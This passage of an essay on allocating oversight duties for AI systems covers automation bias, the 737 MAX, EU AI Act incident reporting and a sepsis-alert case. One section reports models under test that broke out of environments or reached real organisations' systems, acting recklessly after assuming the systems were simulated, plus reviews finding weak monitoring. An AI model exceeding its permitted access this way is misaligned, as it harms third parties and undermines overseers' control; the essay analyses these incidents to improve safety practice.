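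Training doesn't solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 of 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training each. Those given error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for those whose advice was wrong in half the cases. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training helped. Experience seems to offer only partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which wrong suggestions reduced correct readings of mammograms from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers.

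Some studies report much lower figures. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts gave up a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments of tissue samples, or about 7 per cent. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the errors larger. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of an AI system for lung samples in which accuracy fell after AI input in only 0.6 per cent of observations.

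These percentages are shares of all assessments, including those where the AI was right. If an AI system is wrong 2 per cent of the time and people accept a quarter of its errors, they will be misled in 0.5 per cent of cases. An accurate system can do little harm even with a mediocre checker. But a low overall figure doesn't show that the checker would catch the next error, so an employer shouldn't use it to justify giving an operator the duty to catch errors.

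People may also be better at catching certain kinds of error. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a scientist worked with several AI agents on three experiments and detected 12, 12 and 26 per cent of the specialist agents' errors. Catching these often required scientific judgement or looking at the plots, while the agents found many problems in code and logs. The scientist's share looks low partly because the agents were also checking. If the same holds in hiring, software should check that dates are consistent, and the recruiter should judge whether an unusual career suits the job.

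### The Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots get far more training than operators in most industries, yet the designers of the Boeing 737 MAX expected them to correct a system that their manuals didn't describe. On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX 8 crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off. All 189 people on board died, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. Another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia less than five months later.

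The Lion Air aircraft had an automated flight-control function called MCAS, which could push the nose down. On that flight, MCAS relied on a single sensor that gave false readings. PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds* quotes the head of Indonesia's investigating committee as saying that the flight manual and crew training "did not include information about MCAS".

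Boeing's safety assessments for the 737 Max assumed that pilots would recognise unintended MCAS operation and respond correctly. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) found that the accident crews instead faced several alarms and alerts at once. Aerospace America quotes its finding that this combination "did not trigger the accident pilots to immediately perform" the right procedure, and adds that Boeing hadn't tested how pilots would react to all the alerts together. The regulator's guidance was partly to blame. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) reports that the guidance let manufacturers make such assumptions without clearly telling them to consider multiple alerts.

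*Safety board*, by the Associated Press reporters Koenig and Krisher, describes Boeing's position that pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a longstanding procedure. This argument is about pilots' power to intervene, and it has some force because a procedure for overriding MCAS did exist. But pilots also had only minutes to pick out the relevant sign among many others and connect it to a system missing from the manual.

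The crew's performance still mattered. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* says that the final Indonesian report listed nine contributing factors, including how the crew flew the aircraft, ran checklists and communicated. An investigator said that the crash wouldn't have happened if any one of them had been absent. The NTSB's recommendations dealt with the design assumptions and didn't analyse the pilots' actions. Pilots can make mistakes in a task that the manufacturer should never have relied on them to perform unaided.

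### Whether the closest person should have the final duty

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. In her comparison, the operator protects the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside. Passi and Singh apply the term to people who supervise agents and are "better positioned to absorb blame than to prevent harm".

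The term is a warning about misplaced blame, but it doesn't settle which duties an operator should have. The operator sees the live case and can often act sooner than anyone else. She may also know something that isn't in the data, such as a local factory closure last year that would explain gaps in many applicants' employment. If she knows she will have to answer for a decision, she may check it more carefully before she approves it.

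Being close to a case doesn't give a doctor knowledge of the AI system she uses. In *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026) describe a view in which meaningful control requires at least one person who understands the system's real capabilities and recognises their moral responsibility for what it does. They point out that control over medical AI can be spread among developers, managers, doctors and patients. So the person who understands the system may not be the doctor using it.

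Blame also makes people more careful only if they can tell when more care is needed. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were highly confident in about four-fifths of the cases where they missed a defect, so fear of blame might not have led them to look again. If the recruiter could be blamed for every missed error but never for delay, her safest choice would be to restore all 200 hidden applications. The vendor and the chain would also have less reason to fix the filter, because they could blame her.

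The recruiter has the last chance to stop an error, and she should have a duty to use it when a fault passes all four questions. The chain, not the recruiter, should be responsible for whatever else everyone has missed, because it decides how many applications she handles and whether to use the filter at all.

The person running the system can also have a duty to say when she can't do the checking. She knows her own workload better than anyone, and reporting a problem takes a minute. This duty passes the test only if a named manager is required to respond and no one in the supply chain punishes her for speaking up.

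Suppose the filter hides two qualified applicants. For the first, the screen shows "Start date missing, check the original". The recruiter has three minutes and a working "restore" button, but she clicks past the warning. For the second, the screen shows a plausible but wrong year and no warning. She is the last person to handle each application, but she has failed in her duty only to the first applicant, because she ignored the warning about the missing date.

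## Handling risks that come to light after release

A wrong year that triggers no warning may come to light later, perhaps when an applicant complains or the recruiter reads her random sample. The facts needed to explain it are spread along the supply chain. The recruiter has one odd case, the supermarket chain has thousands of scores, the vendor can compare 200 employers, and only the model company can examine the model. The report has to be passed up the supply chain until it reaches a party that can find the cause, and the correction has to reach everyone downstream with the same fault.

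### Tracing a report up and a correction down

Suppose an update to the model introduces a fault. When a CV gives a current job's dates as "2019 to present", the model sometimes records that the job ended in 2019. The filter then treats employed applicants as long-term unemployed and hides many of their applications. Nobody tested for this, because the old version read such dates correctly. The recruiter notices the problem when she opens a hidden application and sees that the applicant still works at a nearby warehouse.

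The table traces her report up to the model company and the correction back down. The deadlines are suggestions for this example.

| Message | What it must contain | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter to chain | Application number, what the screen showed, what the CV says | Same day |
| Chain to vendor | How many similar cases it checked and how many were wrong, its settings, when the fault first appeared, what it has switched off | One working day, even if the count isn't ready |
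| Vendor to model company | Exact model version, an invented CV that reproduces the fault, how often it occurs across employers, which of its own parts it has ruled out | One working day after reproducing the fault |
| Model company to every integrator | Affected versions and dates, what triggers the fault, how often, how it looks, a temporary workaround | As soon as it confirms the fault, even without a fix |
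| Vendor to every employer | Which applications to reopen, what to check for now, when the corrected version starts | Same day |
| Chain to recruiter and applicants | Cases to review and the sign to look for; for applicants, whether they are back in consideration | While the jobs are still open |

The recruiter doesn't have to explain the fault on the form. If she had to, she would probably guess or put off reporting it. The vendor sends an invented CV because it contains no personal data and the model company can test it immediately.

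One recruiter found and reported the fault, but the correction has to reach all 200 employers that have it, as well as companies that use the same model to read contracts and may have it too. Correcting the model doesn't help applicants the filter has already hidden, so each notice sent down the supply chain also needs to say when the fault started and ended. Companies in the chain can then find the affected applications if they kept proper logs.

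The parties can work out their deadlines from how soon the harm becomes hard to undo. Suppose each message takes two days to get through, and the model company needs five days to confirm the fault. If the vendor waits for confirmation, the other employers hear about it after

(2 + 2 + 2) + 5 + (2 + 2) = 15 days

The vendor itself learned of the fault on day 4. If it had sent out a provisional warning then, employers would have heard on day 6. If the fault hides one qualified applicant a day at each employer, the nine days saved are worth

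9 × 200 = 1,800 applicants

Provisional warnings will sometimes be wrong, and employers may ignore them if that happens often. The vendor can reduce this risk by asking for something that takes little effort, such as opening the original CV whenever a job seems to have ended years ago. The supermarket chain can stop the filter from hiding these applicants the same day the recruiter reports the problem, without waiting for anyone else.

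### What the EU AI Act requires after release

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, here the vendor, to collect and analyse data on how the system performs for as long as people use it. The Act recognises that deployers may hold some of this data. But *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) points out that the Act doesn't specify which data they must hand over or who can see the system's automatic logs. The vendor can fill part of this gap in its instructions for use, which deployers have to follow when they monitor the system.

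Article 73 covers serious incidents, which are deaths, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The vendor must report an incident to the authorities as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The report is due no later than 15 days after the vendor or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit falls to ten days for a death, and to two days for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure. The vendor can send an incomplete report first and the rest later.

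The reporting period may begin when the deployer becomes aware of an incident, so if the news takes six days to reach the vendor, the vendor could have only nine days left to report it. Hiding one applicant because of a misread date probably isn't a serious incident. If the fault mainly affects older applicants, it may breach discrimination law and therefore count as one, but only someone who compares age groups would know that.

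Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think its system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes, together with the deployer if the deployer reported the problem. Under Article 73, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the causes. The vendor should therefore save its prompt and settings before changing them, and ask the model company to keep the old version available.

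Like the other high-risk rules, these will not apply to hiring products until December 2027, and even then the Act will require only some of the messages in the example.

| Message | Duty under the Act |
|---|---|
| Chain to vendor | Immediate for a serious incident; less clear for ordinary performance data |
| Vendor to authorities | Yes, within the limits in Article 73 |
| Vendor to model company | No duty to report incidents |
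| Model company to authorities | Only if its model poses "systemic risk" |
| Model company to other vendors | No duty to report incidents, though it must keep its documents up to date |
| Vendor to other employers | Yes, if the product breaks the Act's requirements |

### The gap above the vendor

Whether a model poses systemic risk depends mainly on its capabilities. The Act presumes that it does if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Makers of such models must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office and national authorities without undue delay. Makers of other general-purpose models have no such duties, even if, as Meyers and colleagues note, a product built on their model contributes to a death. If that product also isn't classed as high-risk, the Act's only reporting duty is the product maker's general duty to tell the authorities when it has reason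 to believe its system presents a risk.

Even the makers of the most powerful models don't have to warn the vendors that build on those models about faults. A model maker could learn of a fault from one vendor and report it to the AI Office without telling any other vendor.

Schnurr found a related gap in 2026. A provider investigating a serious incident has to cooperate with the authorities, but the Act creates no equivalent duty between companies. A supplier has to help only as far as its written agreement under Article 25(4) requires. If the agreement doesn't mention investigations, the vendor may be unable to find out whether the harm came from the model or from the vendor's own scoring formula.

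Lawmakers may have had a good reason for leaving ordinary model makers out. Meyers and colleagues suggest the aim was to spare them from monitoring all their customers' products, and to give that work to parties better able to tell whether the model or the product was at fault. This argument works for detecting faults, since the vendor sees how its whole product behaves, but not for spreading warnings, because the vendor has no list of the other companies that use the model. A model company that runs its model on its own servers has such a list and can message them all at almost no cost.

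The 2025 paper suggests that giving one party most of the responsibility can make sense before release, because it avoids duplicated work. After release, it recommends requiring every party to share what the others need to resolve an incident, because nobody can predict which party will have the relevant facts. The paper, which had support or input from Amazon and Microsoft among others, recommends general principles and guidance over detailed rules. Until lawmakers act, the vendor has to rely on its contract. Schnurr's list of what suppliers may need to share is a good basis for the contract's information-sharing clause, since it includes incidents in other companies' products that use the same component.

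### What aviation does differently

Schnurr also suggests that the industry set up a common database of AI incidents, as aviation and cybersecurity have done. Existing AI databases depend largely on voluntary reports from users.

In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and removes names before sharing the reports. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and it didn't involve an accident or a crime. In the EU, Regulation 376/2014 requires aviation staff to report certain events within 72 hours, and their organisation then has another 72 hours to tell the authority. The reports go into a shared European database.

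When the body that collects reports is separate from the one that punishes people, those who find a fault have less to fear from reporting it, and so less reason to avoid finding faults. AI companies could copy this arrangement fairly easily. A shared reporting form would also help the model company recognize when a hiring vendor and a maker of contract software have described the same fault in different words.

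A pilot who flies at the wrong altitude usually finds out, but a recruiter may never learn that an AI filter hid a good applicant. A database of errors that people notice and report would miss most cases like this, so deployers would still need to check random samples of decisions. Voluntary reports also can't show how common a fault is, since forty reports about a model might mean that it is unreliable or only that many people use it. Some reports would reveal weaknesses that attackers could use, so the database would need different levels of access.

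### Models under test that reached real systems

In July 2026, one company's disclosure led another to discover a problem of its own. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing website. Two days later, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began searching the records of its own security tests.

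Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations, three in total. The tests asked the model to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional network. Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In a further assessment that September, Anthropic added a fourth incident from January. An outside partner, Irregular, had built the test environments for all four.

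| Party | What it knew | What it could have checked |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular | How it had built the environment, but not that the connection was open | Every route to the internet before each test; network logs |
| Anthropic | What it had told the model, but not that this was false | Proof that the environment was closed; test records, during or after each run |
| Affected organisations | Nothing about the tests; the two that Anthropic reached first hadn't noticed the activity | Their own logs, though they had no reason to suspect a test |

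Either party could therefore have discovered the open connection, but neither did. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular. It accepts that both could have reviewed the records more thoroughly, and that checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the tests live would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The January incident went undiscovered for about seven months.

The evidence appeared in the records while the tests were still running. In one incident, the model's written reasoning identified its target as a real company. In another, it noted that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet but concluded that the internet was simulated. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a live monitor would have had time to alert someone.

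Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company's security work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of records afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. If Anthropic had reviewed a random 1 per cent of the 141,006 runs, its chance of including at least one of the six would have been

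1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 6 per cent

Even a 10 per cent sample would have missed all six more than half the time.

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced security safeguards to verify before each evaluation that the environment is closed. Testers should also confirm that the task is solvable, because a model that can't reach its intended target is more likely to look elsewhere. They should state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false. A live monitor should alert a person and end any run that goes out of bounds. Giving the tester these duties makes sense because it controls the environment. Anthropic should still check the records itself, since a tester that has misconfigured its environment may also have misconfigured its check.

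Checking the internet connection wouldn't have been enough in every case that summer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests for which the UK government's AI Security Institute had deliberately turned on internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope, and these affected real people and organisations. The institute knew the model had internet access but not how the model would use it. OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, which no review of the settings would have revealed. Finding such a flaw takes deliberate attempts to break out, which Anthropic now has its own models make under supervision.

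Anthropic also had to correct its first explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models' written reasoning repeatedly referred to a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had disregarded strong evidence that the systems were real and pursued their task recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the most serious case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

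A company that relied on the July explanation might have closed its internet connections and thought the problem was solved. An early report is still worth sending, but the sender should state which conclusions are provisional and send any correction to everyone who received the original.

### What independent evaluators add

Anthropic found the fourth incident because it was gathering records for an outside investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of tests that also had internet access. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

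Evaluators can also see what a company leaves out of its published documents. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR read Anthropic's internal version of the report. They assessed the company's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

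A reader of the public report couldn't have reached that conclusion or known which examples to ask for. The review lets outsiders benefit from the withheld examples without seeing them. However, a vendor that reads the review learns that the monitoring is weaker than it looked, but not which failures to watch for in its own product.

METR has disagreed with Anthropic more than once. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR later used extensive non-public data to review the August report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

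Anthropic and OpenAI have since given evaluators more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Сизов (2026) describes the terms in a Ukrainian-language news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. In November, OpenAI announced its own arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

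| | METR's October review | METR inside Anthropic | Evaluators inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Three METR researchers | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Internal risk report only | Company laptops, offices and internal tools; staff encouraged to share information | An agreed scope for each evaluator |
| Can the company stop publication? | Yes, but it didn't | No | No, but it can request a delay |
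| What can the company remove? | Anything, but it removed nothing | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information |

METR can also tell the public whether it considers Anthropic's redactions justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. This helps readers, who otherwise can't tell whether a redaction protects a customer or conceals bad news. OpenAI's power to remove "confidential information" could be much broader than Anthropic's list, depending on how OpenAI uses it.

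The blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, lacks real independence and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with ties that close might have to withdraw from an audit.

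These are serious objections to treating METR as a regulator. They are weaker objections to relying on it as a source of knowledge, since its reviews have publicly contradicted Anthropic on important points. But Anthropic can cut off METR's access, which makes METR least dependable when the findings are worst, so a legal right of access would be safer.

Evaluators inside a model company also see only that company's part of the supply chain. They might discover that the company's monitoring is weak, but they won't learn that a supermarket has started accepting photographed CVs.

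### Facts that nobody can yet obtain

Some facts about a model can't be known by anyone, including evaluators with full access. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal that its models could behave as badly as they did in these incidents. The company says that designing tests that reliably represent how a model will behave in use is an open research problem. A company can't be obliged to predict what nobody can, but it can still have duties about whether to release its model, to whom and how fast.

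The company could restrict the model's use, which protects people immediately. Anthropic's rule that security tests should have no internet access by default is one such restriction. But people lose the benefits of the uses a restriction rules out, and someone has to be able to enforce it, which a developer mostly can't do after publishing its model for anyone to download.

Releasing in stages turns the early users into a source of knowledge. Suppose an unknown fault seriously affects one use in 10,000. A test of 1,000 cases before release has only about a 10 per cent chance of encountering it. If the company first allows 2,000 uses a day for 15 days, there will be 30,000 uses, and the chance that the fault occurs at least once rises to

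1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

On average it would affect three people in that time. With a full release at 100,000 uses a day, it would affect 150 in the same 15 days.

These figures assume that somebody notices and reports every case. If people report only one in ten, the chance of any report during the first stage falls to about 26 per cent, and the company may expand the release believing nothing is wrong. Staging therefore needs active checks and a rule for when to stop. It also exposes the first users to a risk that nobody understands, so they should know about it and be able to refuse. Staging is a bad choice where a single failure could be catastrophic.

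Research can produce the missing fact, but it takes time and may fail. After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic built a simulation of the most serious one. The model involved took severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real world, because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Each developer has reason to let others pay for research that would help them all, so it would be sensible for developers to fund it jointly, or for governments to charge them for it.

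The remaining option is to hold the company that released the model answerable for the harm even though nobody could have foreseen it. This is compatible with the epistemic condition because, as Kiener argues, a party can be answerable without being at fault. The company would have to explain what happened, help put it right and, if the law provides for it, pay compensation. It benefited from releasing early, while the people harmed usually had no say. Expecting to answer for harms it can't foresee also gives it a reason to restrict or stage the release, or to study the model first.

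However, answerability comes too late for the first people harmed, and a small company may not be able to pay. It should therefore apply alongside the other options. Where the possible harm is severe and permanent, the developer should restrict use until research provides better evidence. Where people can notice the harm and undo it, releasing in stages is usually reasonable. The hiring filter falls between these cases, since the chain can restore a hidden applicant at first but perhaps not after somebody else has the job. For the first month after each model update, the chain could let the filter rank applicants but not hide them, while its recruiters compare the rankings with the original CVs.

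## A worked allocation for a hospital warning system

Sepsis is easier to treat early, so many hospitals use software that warns staff when a patient may be developing it. Dividing oversight duties for such a system requires facts from its developer, the hospital and the nurse. One widely used product shows what can happen when a hospital has only the developer's facts.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

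Epic Systems, a maker of patient-record software, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. The model gives each patient a new score every 15 minutes, and staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses. Epic built the model on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

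Epic's information sheet gave the model's AUC (area under the curve) as 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random one without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 27,697 patients with 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18 per cent) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis (67 per cent). It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time.

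Epic's figures reflected how it had defined sepsis, not a miscalculation. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers, Karandeep Singh, explaining that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated each one from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise and when. A later Michigan study, described in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), used only data from before patients had treatment or tests, and found the model no better than a coin toss. A hospital that read "0.76 to 0.83" without Epic's definition of sepsis couldn't have known what the model had learned to predict.

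Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different type of model and a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the tuned version at four health systems, where it beat the first version on every measure. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version without tuning at three Boston-area hospitals. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested it at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals, after it was trained on about 250,000 encounters there.

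| Where tested | Version | Encounters | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Cases found | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 1 | 38,455 | 7% | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Four health systems | 2, tuned | 227,091 | 2.2–7.1% | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Boston area | 2, not tuned | 31,951 | 3.3% | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |
| Mass General Brigham | 2, trained locally | 198,494 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |

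The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the thresholds differ and the 2021 study defined sepsis differently. Even so, the second version clearly ranks patients better, though most of its alerts are still false. None of these studies measured whether it saves lives. Many hospitals were slow to switch. In August 2025, according to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations used the second version and more than 100 still used the first.

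Once a hospital has tuned the model on its own patients' data, the developer can't state the error rates of that hospital's copy unless the hospital measures them.

### An invented hospital

This case is invented, and its figures aren't Epic's. A developer sells a sepsis model inside its patient-record software, so it is both developer and integrator. It reports a sensitivity of 80 per cent (the share of patients with sepsis who trigger an alert) and a specificity of 90 per cent (the share of other patients who don't). It tested the model on a group of patients, 10 per cent of whom had sepsis. The hospital that buys it sees 1,000 patients a day, of whom 2 per cent have sepsis. The hospital's draft policy is that "a nurse reviews every alert".

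| Per 1,000 patients | Developer's test site | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 100 | 20 |
| True alerts | 100 × 0.8 = 80 | 20 × 0.8 = 16 |
| False alerts | 900 × 0.1 = 90 | 980 × 0.1 = 98 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 4 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 80 ÷ 170 = 47% | 16 ÷ 114 = 14% |
| Checking time at 5 minutes an alert | 14.2 hours | 9.5 hours |
| Checking time per case found | 11 minutes | 36 minutes |

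The model is equally accurate in both places, but its alerts are right less often at the hospital. A smaller share of patients there are ill, so a larger share of the alerts are for healthy patients.

No party could have produced the right-hand column alone. The developer has the error rates but doesn't know how many of this hospital's patients are ill or how many nurses it employs. The hospital knows both but can't calculate the number of alerts without the error rates. The nurse knows a proper check takes five minutes. She can also see the patient, who may have a fast pulse because of an infection or because he has just walked back from the bathroom.

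Passing on the wrong fact would be almost as bad as passing on none. Suppose the developer stated in its brochure only that the model finds 80 per cent of cases and that 47 per cent of its alerts are right. The hospital would expect 16 true alerts among about 34 and set aside 2.8 hours a day for checking instead of 9.5.

Whether the policy is feasible also depends on when the alerts arrive. Spread over 24 hours, 9.5 hours of checking is about 40 per cent of one nurse's time, day and night. But Wong and colleagues found that alerts were most frequent just after patients arrived. If half the hospital's alerts come in a four-hour evening rush, the work in those four hours is

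57 × 5 = 285 minutes

and one nurse has only 240. By the end of the rush, nine patients would be waiting for a check, and the last would wait about 45 minutes. *The evolution of sepsis care* sets out the time limits in the 2026 international guidelines. As *The evolution of sepsis care* summarises them, patients who very probably have sepsis should get antibiotics within one hour, and those who possibly have it within three. A 45-minute wait would use up most of the first limit before a doctor had seen the patient. With two nurses in the evening and one at other times, the hospital can keep up.

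The calculation assumes that the developer's error rates hold for this hospital's patients, but they may not. In the Boston-area study, specificity was 99 per cent for patients under 34 but 68 per cent for those over 69. If the hospital's patients are older than the developer's and specificity is 85 per cent instead of 90, there will be 147 false alerts a day, and checking will take 13.6 hours. If sensitivity fell by five points, the system would miss one more case a day, but the workload would hardly change.

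The calculation also counts one alert per patient, but a model that produces a new score every 15 minutes can raise several. Tuttle and colleagues found six false alerts for every true one when they assessed one prediction per patient, and 24 when they assessed predictions throughout each stay. The hospital should therefore ask whether the developer's figures count patients or alerts.

Finally, the two companies' figures must use the same definition of sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, 2.9 per cent of encounters met the clinical definition used to train the model, but only 1.2 per cent met the definition used in US hospital quality reports. If the invented hospital took its 2 per cent from quality reports and the developer used the clinical definition, the hospital would have to recount its cases under that definition before it could rely on the 9.5-hour figure.

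### The completed allocation

The table applies the decision procedure to the invented hospital. "Review nurse" means a nurse whose job for that shift is to check alerts, and "ward nurse" means one who looks after a group of patients.

| Duty | Holder | Fact needed | Document or channel | Deadline | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report error rates | Developer | Test results, definition of sepsis, share of test patients who were ill | Model card, backed by the contract | Before purchase and with each version | Percentages with no definition or illness rate beside them |
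| Warn of updates and faults | Developer | What changed, and what other hospitals have reported | Message to a named hospital contact | Four weeks before an update, same day for a fault | Version number changes without notice |
| Test on local patients | Hospital's analyst | Exact version, and which past and present patients had sepsis | Report on a month of scores that staff don't see | Before the first live alert, and after each update | Model finds under 75% of cases |
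| Set the threshold and staff the checks | Medical and nursing directors | Alerts and missed cases at each threshold, minutes per check, busiest hours | Local test report and staff rota | Before the first live alert, and after any change in staffing | More than 150 alerts in a day |
| Check each alert | Review nurse | Which readings raised the score, and how the patient looks | Alert screen, then the bedside | 30 minutes | Any alert still open after 30 minutes |
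| Watch patients without an alert | Ward nurse | The patient's condition, and when the model can't give a reliable score | Routine observations and a one-line notice on the screen | Every round, starting on arrival | Patient worsens and nobody calls a doctor |
| Diagnose and treat | Doctor | Nurse's findings and test results | Direct call from the nurse | Antibiotics within one or three hours, depending on the probability of sepsis | Treatment after the limit |
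| Count missed cases | Hospital's quality team | Which patients had sepsis without an earlier alert | Treatment records, plus a random sample that a doctor reads | Monthly | More than 25% of cases missed |

The limits of 150 alerts a day and 25 per cent missed cases leave room for chance. The hospital expects 114 alerts a day and 20 per cent missed cases, so ordinary variation would seldom exceed either limit. Whoever sees a sign of failure tells the medical director, who can switch off the alerts the same day and return the wards to their usual screening.

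The local test works well here because the hospital sees about 600 patients with sepsis a month, enough to measure a sensitivity of 80 per cent to within about three percentage points. Staff shouldn't see the scores during the test, because an alert might prompt a doctor to order the tests and antibiotics that are later used to classify the patient as having sepsis.

A doctor reads a random sample of records to count missed cases, because a computer search alone is not enough. The usual clinical definition includes only patients who had cultures taken and received antibiotics, as Wong and colleagues point out, so it leaves out anyone whom both the model and the doctors overlooked.

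The ward nurse's row covers a limitation that Epic found in its tests of the second version. In a patient's first hour, scores vary too much to be useful unless a complete blood count is available. The developer knows about this limitation, but only the hospital knows how fast its laboratory works. At the four health systems, between 10 and 30 per cent of the patients with sepsis met the definition in that first hour without a blood count. A nurse who thought that no alert meant no danger would be wrong about these patients, so the screen should show "no score yet" instead of a low number.

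The developer's two rows need a contract behind them, now that ONC has dropped its disclosure rule.

### Leaving everything to the nurse

A hospital could replace the whole table with one sentence: "The ward nurse must review every alert and is responsible for recognising sepsis." Under this rule, no one has to ask the developer for its error rates, calculate the workload or look for missed cases, although the rule looks safe because a trained person sees every warning.

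The four missed patients trigger no alert, so reviewing alerts can't help them. The nurse can't tell whether the model has become less accurate, since she sees a few alerts a shift and nobody has told her how many should be right. She also can't change the threshold or add a colleague in the evening. Under the four-question test, she could be responsible for checking an alert if the hospital gave her the time, but not for finding every case.

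She would also learn to distrust the alerts. When 14 per cent are right, there is about a one-in-five chance that ten in a row will be false. Suppose she gives each alert one minute instead of five and recognises only half the true ones. The hospital would then find 8 of its 20 cases through alerts, although the model had flagged 16. An investigator who looked only at the eight patients she overlooked would probably blame her, even though the hospital had given her 9.5 hours of checking on top of her other work.

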